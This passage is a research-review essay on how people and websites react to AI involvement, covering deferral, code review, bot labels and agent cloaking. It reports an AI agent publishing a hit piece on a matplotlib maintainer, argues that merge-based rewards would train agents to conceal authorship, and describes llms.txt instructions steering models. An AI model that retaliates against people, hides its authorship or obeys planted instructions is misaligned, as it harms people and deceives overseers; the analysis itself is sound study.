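The rule predicts that deferring these X-rays will raise accuracy on them by 5 percentage points, but it lowers accuracy by 5. Over all 5,000 X-rays, accuracy falls by 1 point instead of rising by 1. The mistake enters through the network's scores, which are based on an accuracy of 90% for the radiologist. If the most likely category has a probability of 85% on each deferred X-ray, its score is 0.85/1.9 = 45%, and the score for "defer" is 0.9/1.9 = 47%. With the radiologist's real accuracy of 80%, the scores would be 47% for the category and 44% for "defer", and the classifier would keep the X-ray.

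Deferred X-rays are harder than average, which lowers the radiologist's accuracy separately from the message. Suppose she got 96% of the whole collection right. The drop from 96% to 90% is a selection effect, which the rule already accounts for by using her accuracy on the deferred X-rays. Only the drop from 90% to 80% comes from the message. A manager who compared 96% before the launch with 80% after it could easily attribute the entire drop to harder cases and leave the message in place.

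Retraining the rule on the radiologist's answers in actual use would fix only part of the problem. Because she is right 80% of the time in that data, the rule would stop deferring these X-rays to her, which gives 850 correct answers. Removing the message might give 900, but the clinic would have no reason to try it, since its newest data would show that she is less accurate than the classifier.

She also learns from the message both that a machine handed her the X-ray and that the X-ray is hard. If being told "a colleague was unsure about this image" would lower her accuracy just as much, there is no actor effect. The rule would still fail, because it relies on answers she gave without any message.

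### What people did when told that an AI had deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested such messages on photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves nearby. The task was to decide whether a photograph showed an animal. The researchers selected 80 photographs that their AI had deferred, half of which it would have classified correctly. The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged all 80, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers randomly allocated the messages to the photographs.

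| Message with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, the opposite of what happened to the invented radiologist. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy. Compared with no message, they gained 5.1 points when the prediction was right but lost 8.7 when it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain that people tended to struggle with the same photographs as the AI. They already agreed with most of its correct answers, so its mistakes could influence them more.

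Bondi and colleagues believe that people concentrated harder once they knew a photograph was difficult. But all participants had learned about the AI beforehand and saw deferral notices on some photographs, so they may have assumed that photographs without a notice were easy for the AI. Part of the 3.5 points could therefore come from carelessness on those photographs.

The message had a small effect compared with the difficulty of the photographs. The volunteers whose labels the researchers used to set the deferral rule were individually right about 96.1% of the time. On the deferred photographs, participants who received no message were right 58.4% of the time. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

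### Separating the news from the choice of cases

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of the missing notice by putting each person in only one condition. They randomly assigned 196 people to three groups, each of which sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The first group knew that an AI had deferred the photographs they received. The second group also received deferred photographs but wasn't told. The third received photographs drawn at random from the whole test set.

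The groups scored 84.5%, 83.7% and 67.1%. The choice of photographs accounts for 16.6 points and the news about the AI for 0.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with about 65 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a 3-point effect in either direction, so it does not contradict Bondi and colleagues.

The deferred photographs were easier than average for people, because this AI estimated where people would do well as well as where it would fail. The AI would have got only 60% of them right. Together, the AI and the informed group reached 80.0% overall, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The deferral rule worked even though the AI had learned about human abilities from labels that people produced without any AI involved, so the usual assumption did no visible harm in this task.

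### An expert can react to the mix of cases

Deferral can change an expert's accuracy even without a message. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first show that deferral rules often give experts a lopsided mix of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two categories made up 3.2% of the training images. When the system deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, it deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer category, depending on the method.

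They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. They randomly assigned people to groups in which 90%, 50% or 10% of the images were smooth. All groups received the same instructions and images from the same two pools. People recognised smooth galaxies 62% of the time when 90% of their images were smooth, 72% when 50% were, and 79% when 10% were, though the difference between the last two groups was not significant. The pattern was reversed for non-smooth galaxies.

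Participants made more mistakes on the common category, whereas research on airport screening finds that people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run, the more often a change of answer was wrong. The researchers call this explanation exploratory.

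The shared pools of images rule out a difference in difficulty. A human supervisor who sent the same mix would presumably have caused the same mistakes, so there is no actor effect either. But the result undermines the idea that e is fixed for each case. Changing the rule changes the mix, and the expert may then answer the same case differently.

### Second readers of mammograms

In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied how the second reader responds to marks left by the first. As in deferral, the second reader receives a case that a machine may already have handled, but this is not deferral because a human reviews every case.

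Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women as second readers. For each radiologist, the researchers separately randomised whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. All marks appeared as identical boxes, so their appearance did not reveal whether an AI or a radiologist had made them.

Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the marks and in 13.6% when they did not. The odds of a correct final decision were also 1.42 times as high with disclosure, which corresponds roughly to a rise from 80% to 85% correct. The paper's abstract attributes the extra corrections to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the comparison in the results pools AI and human first readers. It therefore shows that identifying the first reader helped, but not whether it mattered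 if the radiologists were told it was an AI or a human.

Another result comes closer to showing that it matters who acted. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. But this figure includes cases where the second reader did not know who had made the marks, and the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Isolating the effect of believing that a machine made the marks would require checking whether the gap between AI and human first readers widens when second readers are told who the first reader was. The reported models estimate the effects of the first reader's identity and of disclosure separately, so they do not test this.

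The extra corrections did not make up for the AI's weaker first readings. Final accuracy was 80.8% when an AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. In this study, 85 of the 220 women (39%) had cancer, whereas Sossavi and colleagues assume a rate of 0.6% for ordinary screening. Radiologists who expect to find almost no cancer may react differently to a warning.

An earlier radiology experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Bondi and colleagues describe, varied the belief more directly by labelling advice as coming from either an AI or a human. Humans had written all of the advice, but radiologists rated it lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

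### Choosing what to tell the expert

An engineer could reply that this is no reason to give up learning to defer. If a message changes the expert's accuracy, the designers can pick one that raises it. The notice in the camera-trap experiment raised accuracy, and disclosure helped the second readers of mammograms.

Small differences in what people are told matter. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Task Delegation from AI to Humans*, compared two kinds of information given to people when an AI delegates work to them. Explaining how the AI worked made their answers more accurate, while describing its advantages led them to complete more tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer-detection experiment in which telling people how accurate the AI was made them perform worse. They relied on it too much and became biased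 towards answering that cancer was present. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to carry over to other datasets or to people with other levels of expertise.

Designers therefore have to measure the reaction for their own task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to build a deferral rule from such a measurement. Their participants judged whether statements were true or false after seeing an AI's probability x that the statement was true. The researchers recorded V(x), the share of correct human answers at each value of x. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, following the AI is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The system should then automate a statement whenever

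max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time. The system should then decide by itself. V(x) already accounts for how people respond to the AI's figure, for example by trying less hard or by not changing their minds. In the clinic's case, the same approach would have measured the radiologist's accuracy with the message attached, which would have given 80% from the start.

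Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to predict how accurate five designs would be, then tested all five in a second experiment. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best design automated the statements the AI was confident about and sent people the rest with the AI's probability. Leaving out the probability made no detectable difference.

The method still assumes that people's accuracy at a given x stays the same whatever else the system sends them. Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy study gives a reason to doubt that in general, although the second experiment suggests that it held well enough for fact-checking. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues also estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model that supplied the probabilities. The best design would send people a smaller but still substantial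 share of the statements, yet it would be barely more accurate than full automation. The estimate reuses V(x) rather than data from new participants, so it is right only if people react to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

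## People who treat the same act differently when an AI did it

Experts who receive deferred cases work alongside the machine, but customers, business partners and colleagues who only receive an AI's work can also react to who did it. Their reactions often decide whether the work counts as a success. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured such reactions in a game where players could be misled about whether the other player was a human or an AI.

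### A game with false labels

The game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but either can gain more in a single round by defecting. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds, 350 with another person and 348 with a bot running a learning program called S++. They told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and misled the rest. This separated the effect of the bot's behavior from the effect of believing that the partner is a bot.

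People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. The bots used S++, which rewards cooperation, sometimes forgives a defection and punishes repeated ones. This kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between humans declined. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. Bots that passed as human therefore drew more cooperation than real humans did. Known bots drew less and caught up only late in the game, after cooperation between humans had fallen.

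The opening rounds come close to a direct test of causal neutrality, because they let us compare people whose partners had made the same moves. In the first round, the label made no significant difference. In the second, people were more likely to cooperate with a supposed human, whether their partner had just cooperated or defected. In the researchers' statistical model, believing the partner was human raised cooperation about half as much as a cooperative first move did.

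The label also changed what the bot learned. S++ keeps an "aspiration level", its expected payoff for a round, which starts at the amount each player earns when both cooperate. If payoffs fall short of this level, the program tries other strategies, and as the level falls, it becomes less likely to aim for mutual cooperation. The level fell further in bots whose partners knew they were playing a bot. The researchers had assigned partners at random, so the difference came from what the partners believed, which S++ had no way to represent.

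Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested a remedy, telling another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human. These people behaved essentially like those who knew about the bot but had not received this advice.

### Games in which the label did not matter

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes this "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding and cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced it. The penalty is not universal. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, 128 people shared money in small networks that included clearly labelled bots. Where the bots returned favours, players ended with an average wealth of 248, compared with 228 in networks with unlabelled bots. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either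 direction.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that group behavior predicted cooperation better than the partner's label did. Participants knew that an AI might be among their partners, but they received only anonymous, combined feedback about their group, so they could not tell which contributions were the AI's. This may explain why the label mattered so little.

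The penalty may also arise because people care about who gets the money. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, most people stopped giving up money to benefit a machine partner if nobody received the machine's earnings. This is a sensible reaction to a different outcome, but it would not apply to the online shop, where the same company pays for the refund whether a human or an AI offers it.

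### The same code with and without an AI label

Later experiments concern work that people did with language models. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reviews thirteen experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing. People who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, even if they had used it only for proofreading.

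In these experiments, a human remains responsible and the label describes a tool. Strictly speaking, the actor may therefore be the same under both labels, but the experiments still show how people react to learning that an AI was involved. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers all saw the same code, supposedly written by another engineer. Those who read that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

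Butler and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Microsoft in late 2025. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four code changes. The description of each change ended with a sentence stating whether AI had helped to generate the code. The researchers randomised this sentence and the author's job title. The AI sentence had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of review comments.

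The two results are less contradictory than they look. At the Chinese technology company where Acar and colleagues ran their experiment, 41% of engineers had adopted AI tools. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not and 0.02 among those who had. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. If the two groups reacted there as they did in China, the average penalty would be

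0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46 = 0.03 standard deviations.

Butler and colleagues estimated 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from both zero and 0.03. This does not prove that using AI removes the penalty, because people who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways.

Some participants may also have missed the sentence, which was not highlighted, and the researchers did not ask whether they had seen it. Among reviews with written feedback, 12% mentioned AI when the sentence disclosed its use, compared with 3% otherwise. The data are consistent with an average penalty of up to 0.13 on the researchers' scale, while the Chinese penalty corresponds to about 0.28. If participants who missed the sentence did not react to it, the experiment rules out a penalty of 0.28 among those who noticed it only if at least 46% of participants noticed it.

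Results from other experiments with code are also mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three. In a brain-imaging study with 37 students, from before modern language models, participants accepted changes slightly less often if the label named a machine. In a laboratory study with 28 students, participants put more effort into some kinds of checking when told that a language model had written the code. The largest study showed 385 developers code changes with randomly assigned human or AI labels, and found no statistically supported effect of the labels on whether developers accepted the changes. Developers did accept more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

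*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code that humans had certainly written, because it dated from before October 2021. Some reviewers saw parts of it labelled as AI-generated, with an invented prompt. They spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it differently. A label can therefore slow reviewers down, an effect that acceptance rates do not measure.

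### How reviewers find out that an AI wrote the code

Most public software projects review code on the website GitHub, where a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request. The people who run the project, called maintainers, either merge the change into their code or close the request. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can now write the change and open the request themselves.

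*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes three traces that researchers use to find such requests: some agents have their own accounts with names that identify them as bots, some platforms label the request, and some agents leave a mark in the commit (the saved change and its message). Butler and colleagues note that Claude Code and other agents now add a "Co-Authored-By" line to the message by default. Many projects also require contributors to disclose AI use.

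It is hard to tell from code alone whether an AI wrote it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that machine-written code has no stable visual signature and that the 28 students in the laboratory study often failed to recognise it without help. Reviewers therefore depend largely on names, labels and messages, all of which are easy to leave out. Some labels exist only in the programmer's editor and disappear before anyone merges the code. Contributions recorded as human may include much AI-written code, which would make the difference between human and AI contributions look smaller than it is.

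### What hundreds of thousands of pull requests can show

Most large studies use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests. A selection from more popular projects contains 33,596 of them, about two thirds from Codex. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) compares these with 6,618 human requests and cites an earlier finding that maintainers accept agents' requests significantly less often. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected agent requests in projects that at least 500 users had starred, so maintainers merged 61% of those they decided on.

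The raw gap in acceptance rates combines maintainers' reactions to AI with differences in the tasks agents receive and the code they write, so a lower rate for agents does not show that maintainers dislike AI. Copilot, for example, usually opens a request after a maintainer has assigned it a task, so that maintainer already wants the change, unlike one who receives an unexpected request from a stranger's agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev does not distinguish agents that acted on their own from those that a person called on.

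*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites the closest comparison, a study of pull requests made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged these less often than human-written requests from the same authors to the same projects, so differences in reputation or project standards don't explain the gap. But the same author may give Claude Code duller or larger tasks, and its code may be worse, so the gap doesn't show that maintainers treat the same work differently when an AI did it. The reasons for rejection don't suggest prejudice either. In a sample that researchers classified by hand, most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates of other work, and code that failed to build or pass its tests. However, some reviewers may have abandoned a request because they learned that an AI wrote it.

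*VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46% rejection rate for agents' bug fixes. It notes that two earlier studies of agents' pull requests lacked matched human requests from the same projects, and it adds that comparison. Matching controls for differences between projects, but only an experiment can hold the code itself fixed.

The records are even less informative about how humans judge AI-written code when no human looked at it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared agents' and humans' requests within the same projects. Most agent requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites their finding that 61.4% of agent requests had no recorded human review. When people did get involved, they were often steering the agent rather than independently judging its work.

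Review times are hard to interpret for the same reason. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* measures the time from opening a request to merging or closing it. A request may go through in minutes because the code is obviously right or because its owner merges it without reading it, and it may wait for weeks because it is difficult or unwelcome. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code, but that analysis did not compare reviews of the same code either.

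### The matplotlib episode

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a request because an AI agent had made it, and said so publicly. He describes the events in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on his website The Shamblog. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave AI agents working on their own. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) notes that the agent's profile displayed crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw and related projects.

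The agent had proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three places. Its own account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reports that the change cut the operation's running time by 36%. Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that "this issue is intended for human contributors". The agent then searched his contribution history and published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It also commented "Judge the code, not the coder" on the closed request, with a link to the post.

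The agent alleged hypocrisy because maintainers had merged a change by Shambaugh that saved only 25%. It compared that change with its own as if they differed only in whether a human or an AI had written them, but their code and purpose also differed.

Shambaugh gave two reasons for the closure. First, Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code, because the number of poor AI-written contributions was wearing out its volunteers. Second, he had written up this task to give a beginner some practice and a way into the community, and an AI agent that might soon disappear would not benefit from either. He explained in a second post that describing and measuring the improvement had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

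The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the particular machine, so they would not have merged the change from anyone. But they would have given a human beginner a review and some advice before rejecting the change, whereas they refused the agent immediately.

Nobody knows for certain how much the agent decided for itself. Shambaugh thought a person might have told it to retaliate. According to another post by Shambaugh, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, the operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment, but did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. Willison reported that the agent also published an apology.

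### Why reviewers want to know who wrote the code

Shambaugh's reasons are partly practical. Maintainers have little time, and knowing whether a human or an agent wrote a request helps them judge whether it is worth reading. Suppose a review takes an hour, and half of human requests are useful but only a tenth of agents' requests are. A volunteer with ten hours a month would get five useful changes from reading only human requests and one from reading only agents' requests. Closing agents' requests on sight would then make sense for the project, even though it would unfairly reject the occasional good one.

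Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people who review code how they treat human-written and AI-written requests. About 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written requests, and 61% required more evidence for them. If they still had doubts, 19% would block a request with human-written code, and 44% would block one with AI-written code. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 15% when the code was human-written and for 29% when it was AI-written. The survey recorded what people think they do, and respondents probably had typical AI requests in mind, not identical code with a different label. Their answers are therefore compatible with the experiments that found no effect of labels.

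A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that reviewers did not treat AI authorship as an automatic reason for rejection. They objected to missing explanations, missing tests, and having no one to take responsibility for the code, all of which leave the reviewer with more work. A human author can usually answer questions next week and fix the code next year, which affects the value of a contribution even when the code is identical.

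People also look for a human to hold responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about invented cases of bank hacking. In one version, a person ordered an AI to do the hacking, and in another, an AI ordered a person to do it. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause in both versions. When the person gave the order, participants rated the person's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. A maintainer who wants somebody to answer for a mistake therefore has a reason to prefer a human name on the request, whoever wrote the code.

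### When merged code becomes the reward

Using merges to train or grade coding agents can go wrong in both directions, though it is tempting because maintainers provide the verdicts for free. In an invented example, a company's agent makes speed improvements and documentation changes. Maintainers merge 90% of the speed improvements they read and 60% of the documentation changes they read. If the agent uses its own account, they close half of the speed improvements unread, because many of these tasks are reserved for beginners, but only a tenth of the documentation changes. If an employee submits the work under their own name, maintainers read everything.

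| Kind of change | Merged under an employee's name | Merged under the agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed improvements | 90% | 0.5 × 90% = 45% |
| Documentation | 60% | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |

If the company trains the agent under employees' names, the agent learns to prefer speed improvements. When it later works under its own account, maintainers merge only 45% of its speed improvements, although they would have merged 54% of its documentation changes. If the company trains it under the agent's own account, it learns to prefer documentation changes, as if its speed improvements were poor. But the speed improvements are the better work, and the company would gain by having employees submit them.

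Both merge rates are correct for the conditions that produced them. If the agent will always use its own account and the company only wants merges, 45% and 54% are the right numbers to learn from, but they shouldn't be used to judge how well the agent writes code. Logging requests closed unread separately from those rejected after a review would help the company assess code quality separately from the merge rate.

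Rewarding merges also gives the agent a reason to hide its authorship. Passing its speed improvements off as an employee's would raise the merge rate from 45% to 90%, while writing perfect code under its own account would raise it only to 50%. Training that rewards merges would therefore reinforce concealment far more strongly than better code, unless the designers fix the name and the "Co-Authored-By" line in advance.

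The name of a human author can improve how people rate the work. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, reviewers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a principal engineer rather than a beginner. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations for the code, and did not change how many comments reviewers left. Still, a company that tested one agent under the names of senior staff and another under the names of juniors could mistake the effect of the names for a difference between the agents. Where no human reviews an agent's merge request, a merge may show only that the agent's owner wanted the code.

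### What the law allows people not to know

European law restricts one way these distortions could be avoided, which is to hide the author from everyone who judges the work. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply if it is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The Article also requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

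An AI agent that opens a pull request and answers the maintainer's questions seems to fall under the first duty. An engineer who personally submits AI-written code probably does not, because the maintainer is dealing with the engineer. The Article does not mention source code, and a machine-readable mark need not be visible to a reviewer. The project's own rules then mostly determine whether the maintainer learns about the AI's part.

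The law matters more for experiments with customers. The most revealing group in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study was the people who played with a bot they believed was human. A shop in the EU generally cannot recreate this group by presenting its AI as a member of staff to measure how much the AI label puts customers off. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A notice that "a person or an AI" wrote the message may not be enough either, because customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI.

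The shop could still ask a separate panel to rate finished messages without telling it who wrote them, because the panel does not interact with the system. This would measure the quality of the writing, but panel members may react differently from customers with a real complaint about a parcel. The shop could also have staff write messages under an AI label. Article 50 does not forbid that, although other rules against misleading customers might. Comparing these messages with ordinary ones from staff would show how much the label worsens customers' reactions when a human writes the text. The shop would have to assume that the label has the same effect when the AI writes it.

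## Websites that detect software agents

A code reviewer may overlook a line saying that an AI wrote the code, but a website's software checks every request and can determine what to send before any person is involved. If an agent and its user open the same address and receive different pages, the software itself has made the outcome depend on who acted.

### How a site recognises an agent

A request for a web page normally includes a User-Agent line, which names the software that sent it. An ordinary browser might send "Chrome", while ChatGPT sends "ChatGPT-User" when it fetches a page for someone. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, list this name as one of four kinds of signal that sites can use to detect agents. The others are the network address (which a site can compare with lists that AI companies publish), the browser's technical characteristics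 (such as whether it runs the page's scripts), and behavior over time. *A Whole New World* (2025) gives synthetic mouse movements and instantly completed forms as examples of such behavior. It adds that agents are easier to pick out because they resemble one another much more than human visitors' browsers do.

A name does not prove who sent a request. A cryptographic signature is better evidence. The agent's operator signs the request, and the site checks the signature against a key the operator has published.

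A site that recognises an agent can refuse the request, ask for payment, respond slowly or send different content. It can also present a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Detection is far from perfect. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes tests of several defences against scrapers, automated browsers and AI agents. The results varied greatly with the tool and the model. Combining defences stopped most of the tools, but a series of CAPTCHAs makes a site tiresome for people.

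### One address, two pages

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how the most popular websites respond to different names. They requested each page under 15 names, including Chrome, within a minute or two and in random order. In their main test, the requests differed only in the name. Pages also change on their own, for instance when an advertisement rotates, so the researchers fetched each page three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than this variation. Without that correction, they would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. They got usable results for 4,705 sites.

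| Name sent with the request | Sites that refused | Sites that sent a different page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, repeat visit | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot (collects training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |

If a task requires visiting five of these sites, chosen at random, a program that sends the name ChatGPT-User gets into all five about 30% of the time, compared with 99% for one that sends Chrome's name.

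The table shows only the effect of a name, because the researchers' program made all the requests. To see how sites treat a real agent, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's page-fetching service to request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their program when it used the name Claude-User. The service received 77% of them. It declined to fetch another 14% because of the sites' published rules or opt-outs, and the sites blocked only 2%. Most of these sites therefore seem to refuse programs that claim to be Claude without proof. If the same shares held for all sites that refused the name, the real service would fail to get a page from about 4% of sites instead of 17.7%. The service also runs on different software from the researchers' program, so its address may not explain the whole difference. Developers who test an agent from their own computers under the name it will later use could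 still greatly overestimate how often sites will refuse it.

Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver pages on behalf of many sites, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT-User 27% of the time and the unknown bot 0.9% of the time, which suggests a rule aimed at AI. Sites behind Akamai refused them 45% and 32% of the time, which looks more like a general rule against automated visitors. Developers can't learn much about these refusals from robots.txt, the file where sites state their rules for automated visitors, because 88% of the refusals of agents that fetch pages for users came from sites whose file did not forbid them.

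Sites served different content much less often than they refused requests, and most of the differences were not specific to AI, since the unknown bot often received a different page too. Checking by hand, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, but omitted that text when requests were labeled as coming from Chrome or Google's search crawler. The method compares only text, so it would miss a changed image, and the sites may have changed their behavior since that week in October.

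Sites can also address agents openly. About 17% of the domains that returned a page publish a file for language models called llms.txt. On about 70 sites, the file includes instructions, such as to recommend a particular product or to trust the site's own pages over outside sources. Anyone can open the file, but a person who reads only the page will not see it. In tests with several language models, these instructions influenced the answers even when the models had been warned that retrieved text was untrusted.

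### When a person opens the page to check

People often check an agent's work by clicking on the link it cites. If an agent reports that a hotel charges a cancellation fee and its user finds no fee on the hotel's page, she may conclude that the agent made it up. But the hotel may have sent the agent a different page, or changed the page since. A user may also trust a recommendation when she shouldn't. If an agent recommends a bank after reading sponsored text shown only to agents, the user can open the same article and find no sign that advertising influenced the recommendation.

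Chen and colleagues tested how much such differences matter. Six language models summarised pages and answered questions about them, using either the agent's copy or the browser's. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information. Even two browser copies of the same page led to a material difference in up to 25% of comparisons. The rate was 61 to 78 percentage points above this baseline for pages that were shorter for agents, and 31 to 60 points above it for pages with replaced content. The researchers had selected pages that differed, so these figures show how serious a difference is when it occurs, not how often it occurs.

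A log may not show that a website has refused an agent. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) explains that a server can report success while sending only a CAPTCHA or a product list that reads "Loading". A monitor that counts successful requests would record such a response as a page the agent had read.

The simplest remedy is to save the page as the agent received it and show that copy to whoever checks the work. If the cancellation fee appears in the saved copy, the agent did not invent it. Chen and colleagues also recommend comparing the agent's copy with a browser's and flagging any text that only the agent received. Pages change on their own, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that a site treats agents differently. A checker would need at least two browser copies from about the same time.

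### Handing over at a login

When a site requires a password or a human-verification test, an agent can pause to let its user take over, then continue once the user has logged in. The log then contains steps by both, but the site may keep treating the session as the user's. The result of the agent's next click can therefore depend on who acted several steps earlier, which Cohen and colleagues' fairness condition rules out.

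When a user helps an agent get past logins and tests, neither can take sole credit for the result. In an invented example, an agent receives 100 shopping tasks. On 40 of them, the site requires no login or test, and the agent completes 32. On the other 60, the user handles the login or test, and the agent then completes 48, for a total of 80 successes. Without the user, the agent would have completed 32 tasks, so the user seems to have contributed 48. Without the agent, no tasks would have been completed, because the user only logged in and passed tests, so the agent seems to have contributed all 80. The two contributions add up to 128, which is more than the number of successes, because the 48 tasks that needed both are counted twice.

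The agent's success rate is therefore 80% when a user is available and 32% when it runs alone. A company that plans to run it overnight, when nobody can log in, needs the 32% figure.

The agent also succeeded on 80% of tasks with a handover and 80% of tasks without one, but this does not show that a handover has no effect on the agent's later steps. Sites that require a login may be large shops with well-organised pages, where the agent would do better anyway, which would be a selection effect. The user might also do more than log in while she has control, such as closing a confusing pop-up or choosing the right size. Evaluators can detect this extra help only if the query record covers every step, including the ones she took without being asked.

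It is also debatable whether stopping to ask should count as a failure. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark of how agents deal with blocked pages, gives an agent credit for asking the user when only the user can unlock a page, but none for making up an answer. It separately counts forbidden actions, such as using leaked passwords or sending a false User-Agent. The part of the benchmark based on real sites replays recorded responses, so it cannot show how a live site would treat the agent after a user had logged in.

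### Live sites and private copies

Researchers test web agents either on live sites or on private copies. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives several reasons for avoiding live sites. Their content changes, so a correct answer can become wrong and other researchers cannot reproduce the results. CAPTCHAs also interfere with automated tests. An ordinary copy sends every visitor the same page, whether the visitor is a human or an AI. A score on a copy therefore measures how well the agent uses websites, while a score on live sites also depends on how those sites treat it.

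Adding the sites' defences to a copy is difficult. *Broken Gates* (2026) points out that some defences score the visitor's browser and behaviour during the session without ever showing a test, so researchers have nothing to save and replay.

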